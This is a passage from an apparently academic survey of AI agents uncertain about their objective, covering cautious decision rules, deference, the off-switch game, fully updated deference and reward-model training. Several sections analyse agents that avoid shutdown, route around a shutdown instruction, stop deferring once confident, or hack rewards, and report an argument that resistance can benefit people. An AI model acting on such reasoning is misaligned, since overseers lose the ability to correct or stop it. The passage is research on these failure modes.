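| Better under every candidate | None | No | No | No |

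### Experiments with cautious agents

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) had an agent maximize a weighted sum of its average performance across reward functions and its CVaR, the average over only the worst cases. In one test, a factory can replace parts in its aging equipment or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average but occasionally costs an enormous amount. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior, and the agent received no further evidence. With all the weight on the average, the agent never replaced anything. With all the weight on the worst 1% of cases, it replaced parts some of the time in the two middle stages of wear and always in the last. Intermediate weights greatly improved the worst cases with only a small loss of expected value.

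In another test, a demonstration showed that white squares were better than red ones but not by how much. An agent maximizing CVaR still cut through one red square, because white squares might also carry a large penalty and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. An agent that maximized CVaR relative to the demonstrator's performance avoided red entirely, since the demonstrator had never stepped on it. A designer who wants a cautious agent therefore has to specify what counts as a loss. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), points out that an agent measured against the demonstrator imitates where it is unsure what is good, but can still do better than the demonstrator where it is confident.

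In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent can discover for itself which action is cautious. Their agent saw pictures of handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 otherwise. An eleventh action, "help", always gave a reward of 0.25. They trained a large set of neural networks to predict the rewards, then showed the agent pictures of clothes or letters and gave it no more feedback. The agent repeatedly drew $N$ of the networks and improved its policy against the average of the $k$ that predicted the least reward for it.

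When each unfamiliar picture was a separate problem, the most cautious agent, with $k=1$ and $N=20$, chose "help" for 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. That was 46 and 69 times as often, respectively, as agents that each relied on a single network. The letters it tried to name were mostly ones like *o* and *s* that look like digits. On real digits it chose "help" less than 2% of the time. "Help" gave the agent no information, so the only reason to choose it was the guaranteed reward of 0.25. The comparison also included agents with $k=N$, which average, and caution increased as $k/N$ fell, so the decision rule caused at least part of the effect.

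Two of their other results matter to a designer. When the agent needed one policy for all the clothes pictures at once, it chose "help" only 29% of the time. A network that predicts low rewards for one picture may predict high rewards for another, so the worst networks for the whole collection are less extreme. The agent's caution therefore depends on whether it assesses risk one decision at a time or over many together. When they added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, lowering $k$ didn't make the agent cautious, because it hadn't learned that "help" was reliable.

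Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried the same method on their plant-watering robot. The robot saw its rewards in only half of a room, and the other half contained unfamiliar types of plants. An agent with a single reward model watered one of these types about four times per episode, more than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half. Agents using 500 reward models watered that type about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants slightly more than before. But averaging the worst five of ten models gave almost the same results as using only the worst one, and the reported comparison doesn't include an agent that averaged all ten, so much of the improvement may come from having many models instead of one. It was also not specified whether the unfamiliar plants needed water, so the cautious robots may have failed to water plants that did.

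Work from 2026 applies similar ideas to language models, mostly to prevent reward hacking, in which a system scores highly on a learned reward while failing at what people wanted. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) treats each of several trained models as a separate estimate of the true reward and optimizes the lowest estimate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies systems that generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. It proves that penalizing unfamiliar answers helps in a theoretical model that it describes as too simple to be realistic.

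*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards on which value estimates or human raters disagree. In grid worlds and simulated robots, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, though the three human raters were simulated. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where there is most disagreement, so it can miss a mistake that all the estimates and raters share. Every rule in this section that looks for the worst candidate has the same weakness, because it cannot detect a mistake common to all the candidates.

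Caution at one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its starting behavior while it trains on fixed data can lead to more reward hacking when it later learns from live feedback. Designers often use this constraint for the same purpose as guarding against the worst objective, though it is a different kind of caution.

### Letting the candidates vote

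A designer who can't put the candidate objectives on a common scale can give each one a vote. Lehman and Ecoffet start from the principle that a moral theory's influence should depend only on its probability, not on the size of the values it assigns. They turn two voting methods into algorithms for agents that act over many steps.

Under variance voting, which divides each candidate's values by their standard deviation, the machine cuts when the probability of "timber" exceeds about 55%, instead of 65%. Once the standard deviations are fixed, this is the same as maximizing a single reward with different weights from the original average, so the machine still behaves like one with a known objective.

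Nash voting treats each candidate as a strategic voter with a budget of votes to cast for or against actions over time, weighted by the candidate's probability. A candidate that slightly prefers cutting to thinning may put all its votes on cutting. An action that is no candidate's favorite, such as thinning, then can't win, however good a compromise it is. Candidates also use their votes just as freely when little is at stake for them, so raising the stakes for one candidate doesn't increase its influence.

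By Arrow's theorem, any voting method without randomness has at least one of three defects: one candidate alone determines the outcome, the method sometimes picks an action that every candidate ranks below the same alternative, or an irrelevant option can affect the result. Variance voting has the third defect, as rescaling by range did. For example, adding the option of burning the trees down raises the threshold for cutting from 55% to 66%.

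### Preferences with gaps

The remaining option is to avoid trading the candidate objectives off against each other. An agent with incomplete preferences ranks one action above another only if it is better under every candidate. Such an agent needs no common scale, but in the garden example it can't rank any of the three actions, because in every pair, each action is better under one candidate and worse under the other.

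In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues argue that agents should allow for such gaps in preferences because people have them. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting people say they can't compare the two. Suppose an owner cares about both timber and trees, and makes each forced choice by weighing one against the other, with weights that vary slightly from day to day. The owner will sometimes reverse a choice and look irrational without having made a mistake.

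Their formula shows how large this effect can be. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the advantages of one option over another by the owner's two standards, $t$ is the average weight on the first standard, and $s$ measures how steady the weight is, the owner picks that option with a probability of about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{t\,d_1+(1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1-d_2|}\right),\qquad \tau=\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{s}}$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution. Cutting beats thinning by 7 for timber and loses by 13 for trees. With $t=0.7$ and $s=50$, the owner chooses cutting about 78% of the time and thinning about 22%.

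They showed earlier that a robot certain of someone's utility function never defers to a person whose choices look noisy. Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can make their choices look noisy, and so remove the robot's reason to defer. They prove that no action is better than deferring for an uncertain robot with a rational human, if the robot keeps a separate payoff for each standard and the person can say that two options are incomparable. But there may also be no action better than acting without asking, so this doesn't establish that the robot should defer. The designer still has to specify what the robot does when it can't rank its options. In their model it keeps to the status quo. For the machine at $p=0.8$, that would mean leaving the trees, for a payoff of 0.8 instead of 6.

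### A priority that no amount of work outweighs

Benavoli and colleagues use a different kind of preference for the off switch. They want a robot that neither blocks a shutdown when told to stop nor causes one when told to continue. No finite bonus for obeying the instruction can guarantee this, because the value of enough extra tasks would exceed it. For example, if the bonus is 100 and evading shutdown lets the robot finish 15 more tasks worth 7 each, it gains 105 by evading, more than the bonus it gives up. An infinite bonus would make the differences between tasks too small to matter, so the robot couldn't choose among them.

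Their solution gives each action two scores, the first for obeying the shutdown instruction and the second for the task. The robot compares the second scores only when the first are tied. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater one. The designer has to decide which score takes priority but doesn't need to set an exchange rate between them.

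Strict priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. As Benavoli and colleagues note, a robot whose top rule is never to kill might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They reply that "shut down when told" is a much clearer rule and that people can prepare for its consequences, as a pilot can take over from an autopilot. That helps, but a robot that thinks any task might slightly reduce its chance of hearing the instruction would still have reason to do nothing except listen. They also doubt that a robot would reliably learn the priority from examples of people's choices, and suggest building it in, though how to do that is still an open question.

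### Refusing free information

Good's theorem says that an agent that maximizes expected value never expects to lose by making a free observation, but agents that follow other rules can. One such rule is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on its rank among the possible outcomes. One version starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement from one outcome to the next, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

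With $p=0.8$, cutting scores −10 + 0.64 × 20 = 2.8, so this machine thins for 3. Now a neighbor offers a free hint that is right 60% of the time. If the neighbor says "timber", $p$ rises to 0.857, cutting scores 4.7, and the machine cuts. If the neighbor says "kept", it thins. Before the hint, the machine therefore faces a 48% chance of 10, a 44% chance of 3 and an 8% chance of −10. It scores this prospect at

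$$-10+0.92^2\times 13+0.48^2\times 7\approx 2.6$$

This is less than 3, so the machine refuses the hint, even though listening and acting on it would be worth 5.32 on average. If it had to listen, it would prefer beforehand to thin regardless of what the neighbor said, but on hearing "timber" it would cut instead. It refuses hints that are between about 51% and 64% accurate and accepts more accurate ones.

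Buchak's explanation, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that evidence can mislead, and the gains from good evidence don't always make up for that risk. In the garden, the risk is the 8% chance that the neighbor says "timber" about an owner who wants the trees kept. She considers it rational to refuse evidence in such cases. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) go further, arguing that if her kind of risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even as a way of forming beliefs. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak answers two critics who hold that only maximizing expected utility is rational. One of them, Rachael Briggs, objects that agents like Buchak's lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions.

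Neth's practical concern is that an agent loses its reason to defer to people if it refuses to learn what they want. He says imprecise probabilities can also cause such refusals. Even an agent that maximizes expected value may refuse if it doesn't fully trust itself to update correctly. In the garden with $p=0.6$, a 55% hint has no value to a machine that uses it properly. If the machine thinks there is a 10% chance that it would overreact to "kept" and leave the trees, listening lowers its expected value by about 0.06. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so Neth expects real agents to have some doubt about their own updating.

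Designers could build only agents that maximize expected value, but Neth replies that many people dislike risk and ambiguity, and may want machines that share their attitude. A designer of such a machine could have it commit to a plan before it hears the free hint. The hint then can't hurt, because the machine can plan to ignore it. But the machine has to keep to that plan even after the neighbor says "timber", when cutting looks better by its own rule.

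## How long the effect lasts as the agent learns

An agent whose objective never changes has fewer reasons to ask, wait or defer as it learns. It may learn which objective is right and then act as if it had always known, or it may run out of evidence first and then act on the average of the remaining candidate objectives.

In the garden example, the machine starts with a probability of 0.6 that the owner wants timber and 0.4 that the owner wants the trees kept. If the owner phones and says "timber", the machine cuts the trees and has nothing more to ask. Suppose instead that it finds a letter that raises the probability of "timber" to 0.8, and that nobody will hear from the owner again. Cutting now has the highest expected value, so the machine cuts. It will be wrong about one in five such owners, but by the averaging result, its remaining doubt no longer affects what it does.

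### Why learning has to slow down

A Bayesian agent can't keep making large changes to its probability for a fixed fact. Let $p_t$ be the machine's probability of "timber" after $t$ observations. Whatever it observes next, its new probability has to equal the current one on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\mid h_t\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[p_{t+1}^2\mid h_t\right]-p_t^2=p_t(1-p_t)-\mathbb{E}\left[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\mid h_t\right]$$

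The quantity $p(1-p)$ is a measure of uncertainty. It is 0.25 when $p$ is one half and zero when the agent is certain. So the expected squared change at each step equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When we add up the steps, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right]=p_0(1-p_0)-\mathbb{E}\left[p_T(1-p_T)\right]\le p_0(1-p_0)$$

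For the garden, the total expected squared change is at most 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A perfectly reliable phone call produces all of it at once. If the machine instead gets a series of independent hints that are each right 80% of the time, the first contributes 0.084, the second 0.042 and the third 0.031. However the evidence arrives, at most 24 observations can each produce an expected squared change of 0.01 or more.

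The limit doesn't determine when the agent learns. If its owner says nothing for nine years and then phones, the agent is as uncertain in the ninth year as it was in the first.

The expectation in the formula is also the agent's own, so the limit can fail if the agent's model is wrong. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use this to test whether beliefs are rational. Among more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, they found that beliefs moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. A designer could run the same test on an agent. By their formula, if the machine starts at 0.6 and its model is right, the chance that its squared changes in belief add up to more than about 2.6 is less than 5%. But they also show that a single run can't establish that beliefs moved too little, so an agent that grows confident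 in small, steady steps will pass the test even if it is confident of the wrong thing.

### When questions stop being worth asking

Once $p$ is above 0.65, the machine would cut the trees if it could not ask. A perfect answer then helps only if the owner wants the trees kept, in which case it raises the payoff from −10 for cutting them to 4 for leaving them. The expected gain from the answer is therefore $14(1-p)$. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, it stops being worthwhile when $p$ reaches about 0.993.

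Deference fades in a similar way. Suppose the owner can veto the cut, a veto leaves the trees standing, and the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$ whichever objective is right. Proposing the cut is better than cutting without asking if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{14(1-p)}{14-4p}$$

| Probability of "timber" | Value of a perfect answer | Error rate that ends deference |
|---|---|---|
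| 0.8 | 2.8 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | 0.14% |

When the agent is nearly certain, the threshold for the owner's error rate is roughly $1.4(1-p)$, so each time the agent's doubt shrinks by a factor of ten, the owner's error rate must too. At $p = 0.999$, the owner would have to be right about 99.86% of the time. Few people are that reliable, which is why Neth expects a confident enough agent to stop deferring.

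The machine may reach that point quickly. Each 80% hint multiplies or divides the odds of "timber" by four. To get from 0.6 to 0.993, the machine needs four more "timber" hints than "kept" hints, which takes about seven hints on average if the owner does want timber. One more hint loses its value even sooner, once $p$ passes 0.88, because the machine would then cut even if the hint was "kept".

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, find much the same pattern for a software agent that defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a human which move to make. As in the off-switch game, any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs makes asking worthwhile if the human is perfectly rational, and asking never helps if she answers at random. Averaged over many pairs of simple games, the highest human error rate at which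 the agent would still ask rose almost in proportion to its uncertainty.

Two robots that serve the same person can behave less predictably. When the best action for each robot might depend on what the other did, a robot sometimes became more willing to ask as the human became less rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues leave open whether agents that keep training would "learn their way" out of the conditions in which they ask.

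### What renews the uncertainty

The limit of 0.24 assumes that the right objective never changes. Suppose owners who want timber change their minds at a rate of 2% a year, and the machine was certain of "timber" in January. By the next January, its probability of "kept" has risen to about 0.02, and a perfect answer is worth about 0.28. If a question costs 0.1, the machine should ask again before any cut it makes after about four months.

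An agent that allows for changes in its owner's preferences never permanently stops asking about them. But the designer has to tell it that preferences can change and roughly how fast. If the designer sets the rate to zero, one clear answer will permanently end the agent's questions, even if the owner later changes their mind. Allowing for change also brings back the problem of agents that influence what people want.

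New situations renew uncertainty too. A machine that knows exactly what its owner wants done with the apple trees may not know what to do with the hedge. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* studies an agent that never encounters the same situation twice. It asks a mentor what to do when its situation is too unlike those it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it has learned. Plaut and his co-authors prove that the share of steps at which it asks and its average shortfall from the mentor's performance both tend to zero, though the total number of questions can still grow without limit.

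Their bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about a million times as many with nine. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might learn much faster, but they suggest that an agent in a complicated world could have something to ask about for a very long time.

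This agent has no prior over objectives. It asks when a situation is unfamiliar, so a mistaken belief about what people want can't stop it from asking. But it needs a good measure of how similar situations are.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objects that an agent will eventually learn all it can and then act like any agent with a fixed objective. He also argues that an agent that foresees this may stop deferring while it is still uncertain.

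Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives an example. An AI gives each of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, a one-third probability of being the right one. No outcome is nearly best under all three. The AI believes that people know which one is right and would achieve fairly good outcomes under it if left to themselves. It has started to pursue $U_1$ when it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong and gives the other two a probability of one half each.

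The example has no numbers, so suppose the best outcome the AI could achieve under the right function is worth 100, pursuing the wrong function is worth 0, and people acting alone would achieve 70.

| Policy | If $U_2$ is right | If $U_3$ is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pursuing $U_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to $U_2$ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to $U_3$ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Compromise between $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 55 | 55 | 55 |
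| Shut down and leave it to people | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn more, then act | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If the AI had only the first five policies, it would shut down, even though people are less capable than it is. This depends on the compromise being poor. If the two candidates were paperclips and staples, a universe with half of each would probably be better than anything people would do. But the sixth policy is better than shutting down. The AI stays on, finds out which function is right, and then pursues it, with 5 subtracted for the time spent learning.

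Under the sixth policy, the AI listens to the human but avoids shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* ruled this out by making the switch the robot's only source of information. With these numbers, avoiding shutdown is better if the AI expects to identify the right function more than 75% of the time.

A designer might try to remove the sixth policy by making the AI believe that it can never learn which function is right. Arbital argues that this would also remove the AI's reason to shut down. Shutting down is attractive because people would act differently depending on which function was right, but then the AI could learn which one it was by watching them. If people would do the same thing in both cases, with good results in both, the AI could probably find a compromise that worked out even better. If the right function had no connection to human behavior, the AI would have no reason to defer and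 would act on the average of the functions.

### Whether this is a problem

In the table, people get 95 instead of 70 when their AI avoids shutdown. If one of the AI's candidate objectives is what they want, its resistance makes them better off. Other defenders of assistance games therefore agree with Shah that the objection applies only if the AI's beliefs are wrong, for example because the true objective is missing from its list. On this view, the problem is misspecification and has little to do with deference.

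A related reply is that critics are asking for something impossible. An agent that let people correct it forever would have to ignore mounting evidence that they were confused. Suppose the gardening machine is at $p=0.999$, and an owner who is right 99% of the time tells it to keep the trees. About 91% of the owners who say this to a machine in its position actually want timber, so if its 0.999 is justified, it should cut. If the owner repeats the answer and the second answer is independent of the first, $p$ falls to about 0.09 and the machine should leave the trees alone. So a confident agent can still respond to correction, though it needs more of it. (An owner who is confused may of course make the same mistake twice.)

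A sensible agent might also notice when its whole list of candidate objectives must be wrong. If terrified people beg it to stop, and the chance of that was one in a billion under every candidate, it should suspect that it has missed something. But Bayes' rule never raises a probability that starts at zero, so the designer has to set aside some probability for objectives that aren't on the list, and decide what the agent should do if one of them seems to be right. If the designer sets aside one part in a million, evidence favoring an unlisted objective by a billion to one would leave odds of about a thousand to one that the list is incomplete.

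People who worry about fully updated deference can accept much of this. Like Neth, they wanted deference to make a good prior unnecessary. If it doesn't, the designer still needs a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Uncertainty might still help for a while, because if agents take a long time to learn all they can, people may be able to keep improving the prior as the agents become more capable.

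Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell said an AI could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He also saw no harm in an AI that only keeps observing, and thought it would ask first if observing might do damage. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops learning when the value of more information no longer justifies gathering it, which can happen before the AI is certain. He expects that, for any learning rule anyone can currently state, the average of the objectives the AI still considers possible will then be far from what people value.

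Russell added that if maximizing a slightly wrong objective gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still do far better than on their own. That is true, but an objective that scores 99.9% of plans correctly can still lead to disaster. If an AI scores 999 out of 1,000 plans correctly but mistakenly rates the last one, a disastrous plan, above all the others, it will pick that plan. A small error is harmless only if it doesn't affect the plans the AI is likely to choose.

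According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement seems to be about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that people can't correct. If the agent's prior and its model of human behavior are right, people benefit when it stops deferring to them.

### When the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can make things go wrong. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. Since $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

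The faulty robot has the right prior over $\theta$ and can learn its value from the human's advice. But the risky action looks better to it for both values of $\theta$, so no advice will change its choice. It loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1. Even with ideal advice and everything else going well, the expected value of using the robot is −1.05.

Carey then lets the human tell the robot to shut down before the damage is done. The faulty robot ignores the instruction because it thinks carrying on is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey, the human can get an expected value of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and shutting down any robot that takes the risky one. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the shutdown instruction works, it takes that route, and the expected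 value is negative again.

Two obvious fixes don't work well. If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and the human gets nothing. If it gets exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on, it accepts shutdown when the detour would bring slightly less reward and takes the detour when it would bring slightly more.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse on average by disobeying when it expects to gain from it, but their theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's posterior is correct. The faulty robot has no candidate objective under which the risky action is bad, so it won't learn the truth however much it observes. Milli and colleagues also suggested a check in which the robot obeys for a while, tests whether its model predicts the human's orders, and always defers if it doesn't. Carey describes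 a robot that passes this check and still fails. It can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. The human always chooses the good action, so the robot predicts the label perfectly, but it then performs the bad action every time.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some methods are more fragile than others. This is a fair defense of assistance games in general, but not of relying on them for an off switch.

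### What behavior can't settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an agent with a rough model can't correct it just by watching people, however long it watches. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the behavior we see.

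An owner who never touches the trees might want to keep them, might want timber but be very bad at getting it, or might want nothing in particular and act out of habit. In the proof, the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this sort of problem, doesn't work here either. Any explanation of someone's behavior has a counterpart with both the reward function and the planner reversed, in which the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it. This counterpart fits equally well and takes only slightly longer to describe. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, such as one in which people are perfectly rational and value every action they take for its own sake. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include details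 such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

This is the kind of uncertainty that never goes away, so the agent has to act on an average. Suppose it gives probability $w$ to a reward function $R$ and $1-w$ to its opposite, $-R$, each with a planner that fits the behavior. The average objective is

$$wR+(1-w)(-R)=(2w-1)R$$

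The agent acts exactly as if $R$ were right when $w$ is above one half, does the reverse when $w$ is below one half, and is indifferent between outcomes when $w$ is exactly one half. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so nothing the person does can change $w$, and it stays where the designer's prior set it.

People manage to work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as acting sensibly, and that these don't come from observation alone. They hope that an agent with a few such assumptions could learn the rest from data. The agent still can't use behavior to check the assumptions it started with.

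More data can make things worse if an assumption is wrong. Suppose the owner wants timber but keeps putting off signing the order to cut. The machine assumes that owners make only random mistakes, so it treats each week without a signature as twice as likely if the owner wants to keep the trees. After eight weeks, its probability of "timber" has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.006. A perfect answer now seems to offer a gain of only about 0.06, less than the 0.1 lost by asking, so the machine doesn't ask, though one question would have revealed the mistake. The squared weekly changes in its probability add up to only about 0.07, so the test based on belief movement wouldn't reveal anything wrong.

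*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* raises a related difficulty. In an assistance game, the AI usually forms its own beliefs about the world and infers only the person's tastes from their choices, even though those choices also depend on the person's beliefs. An owner might ask the AI to spare a tree because it looks healthy. If the AI knows the tree is rotten and assumes the owner knows too, it will conclude that the owner likes rotten trees.

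### Safeguards that don't depend on the agent's doubt

Carey suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The system should have no reason to damage or avoid the module and a slight reason to keep it, even if its prior or reward function is wrong. In 2017, Carey thought someone could probably describe such a system within the assistance game framework. *Human Control* (2023) reported that no known algorithm gave a system a reason to accept corrections across a range of plausible toy examples.

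*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to do what a human wants, which is itself hard to arrange. It instead proposes a way to convert any goal into one under which the agent accepts updates, using rewards based on predictions. This method doesn't need a correct prior over human preferences. The quality of the original goal still matters. For example, shutting down shouldn't itself cause harm.

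Another reason for a designer not to let the agent decide whether to allow a veto is that the agent estimates the veto's value using the same model that might be wrong. Suppose the gardening machine puts the probability of "timber" at 0.999, and the owner's answers are wrong 1% of the time. By the machine's estimate, letting the owner veto the cut lowers the expected value by about 0.09, so it would choose not to ask. But the designer thinks there is a 5% chance that the machine has misread the evidence and that the probability should still be 0.6. For the designer, the probability of "timber" is then about 0.979, and the veto raises the expected value by about 0.19, so the designer should build it in.

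## Testing whether a built system acts on its uncertainty

A designer can test whether an agent acts on its uncertainty by putting it in pairs of situations that have the same average objective but differ in one feature. The designer can vary whether an answer about the objective is available, whether it could change the agent's choice, how hard it is to get, and whether the agent can undo its action.

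In the garden, the owner wants timber with probability 0.6 and wants the trees kept with probability 0.4, so the average objective favors thinning. The owner answers questions truthfully, and each question carries a penalty of 0.1 unless the table gives another figure.

| Feature | Case A | Case B | What the uncertain machine should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Nobody can reach the owner | The owner answers the phone | A: thin. B: ask and obey |
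| Effect on the choice | The owner will say only whether they would sell or burn any wood | The owner will say whether they want timber | A: thin without asking. B: ask and obey |
| Cost | A question costs 5 | A question costs 0.1 | A: thin without asking. B: ask and obey |
| Reversibility | The owner will phone tonight, and the machine can undo today's work | The owner will phone tonight, and the machine can't undo today's work | A: thin today. B: leave the trees today |

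(Owners who want their trees kept are equally likely to say "sell" or "burn", so that answer reveals nothing useful.)

A machine certain of the average objective would thin the trees in all eight cases. A machine that asks by default would ask about selling and burning as readily as about timber, and would give up 5 to get an answer worth 4.6. Counting an agent's questions therefore isn't enough to show that it acts on its uncertainty.

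A tester can easily change the average objective by accident. Suppose the tester makes the trees rare oaks, so that cutting or thinning them is worth −20 to an owner who wants them kept. Even an agent certain of the new average would leave them alone, so leaving them alone would not show that an agent is acting on its uncertainty. Telling the agent when to ask also invalidates the test, because an agent that only follows instructions will pass.

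### Agents built as assistance games

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues compared agents that solve an assistance game with agents that first learn a reward function and then maximize it. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is at work and can't say which filling she wants. The assistance agent plans for an answer it doesn't have yet, so it makes the crust, which every pie needs, and waits to ask about the filling. The environments were very simple, though, and for years assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

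*AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, describes a much larger game. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores 1, and each incorrect one scores −1.

The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant trained with PPO could build a house from a known plan but was little help when the plan was hidden. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' own algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each location and predicts what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions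 to search through possible sequences of actions.

They tested the assistants on unfamiliar houses with a simulated person:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best modified PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The first PPO assistant was trained on the same assistance game as AssistanceZero, so training an agent in a game where the objective is hidden from it and worth learning about doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn about it.

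They also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that had learned to predict people's building actions and then to imitate a human expert. A more realistic simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitator's help and 179 with AssistanceZero's. Real participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and a human expert's at 4.0.

When someone outlined a foundation, AssistanceZero would dig it out. In one case it built the walls too tall, and after the person broke one extra block, it removed the rest. An agent certain that the person wanted the average plan would have ignored the correction.

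This is good evidence that the assistant responds to information about its objective. The evidence doesn't cover the other features in the test, because the assistant couldn't give anything up in exchange for an answer and could remove any block it had placed. An assistant that updated its probabilities and always acted on the current average, without planning to learn, might also have responded to the correction. The imitator was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers recorded only nine episodes with a human expert assisting.

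On the theoretical side, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

### Why training from human feedback leaves a single score

Most language models instead learn how to behave through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The developers usually assume that people choose like the noisily rational human of the off-switch game, with $\beta$ set to 1 and $U$ replaced by the difference between the two responses' scores.

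The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. At this stage, the score serves as a known objective, with no hidden $\theta$ and no observation that could show the score to be wrong.

A single score can also differ from the average objective. Suppose developers ask many garden owners to compare the three jobs in pairs, and each owner always picks the job they prefer. The 60% who want timber prefer cutting to thinning, and thinning to leaving the trees. The other 40% have the opposite order, so every comparison splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for cutting, 0 for thinning and −0.27 for leaving the trees. A machine trained on these scores cuts, even though thinning has the higher average value. The comparisons recorded which job each owner preferred but not by how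 much, so a loss of 13 to one owner counted no more than a gain of 7 to another.

The reward model would give the same scores if every owner wavered and picked cutting over thinning 60% of the time. Asking this owner would settle what they want only if they have a steady preference.

*AssistanceZero* adds that rating one response at a time discourages clarifying questions. In the garden, asking is worth 7.6 only because of what the machine does with the answer. Someone who rates the question alone sees a response in which none of the work has been done.

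A model trained on a fixed score can still learn to ask questions. If developers score whole conversations with users who want different things, what the user wants becomes a hidden state, and a model that asks good questions will score higher. The paper suggests training language models this way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging at the end whether the assistant completed it.

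### Keeping several reward models

Developers can train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat the differences between them as uncertainty. The effect on the agent depends on how they combine the models' scores. If they train the agent on the mean score, the averaging result applies, and the agent behaves as it would with one reward model that gave that mean. If they use the lowest score, as some of the cautious training rules do, the agent avoids responses on which the models disagree, but it still has no reason to ask for clarification.

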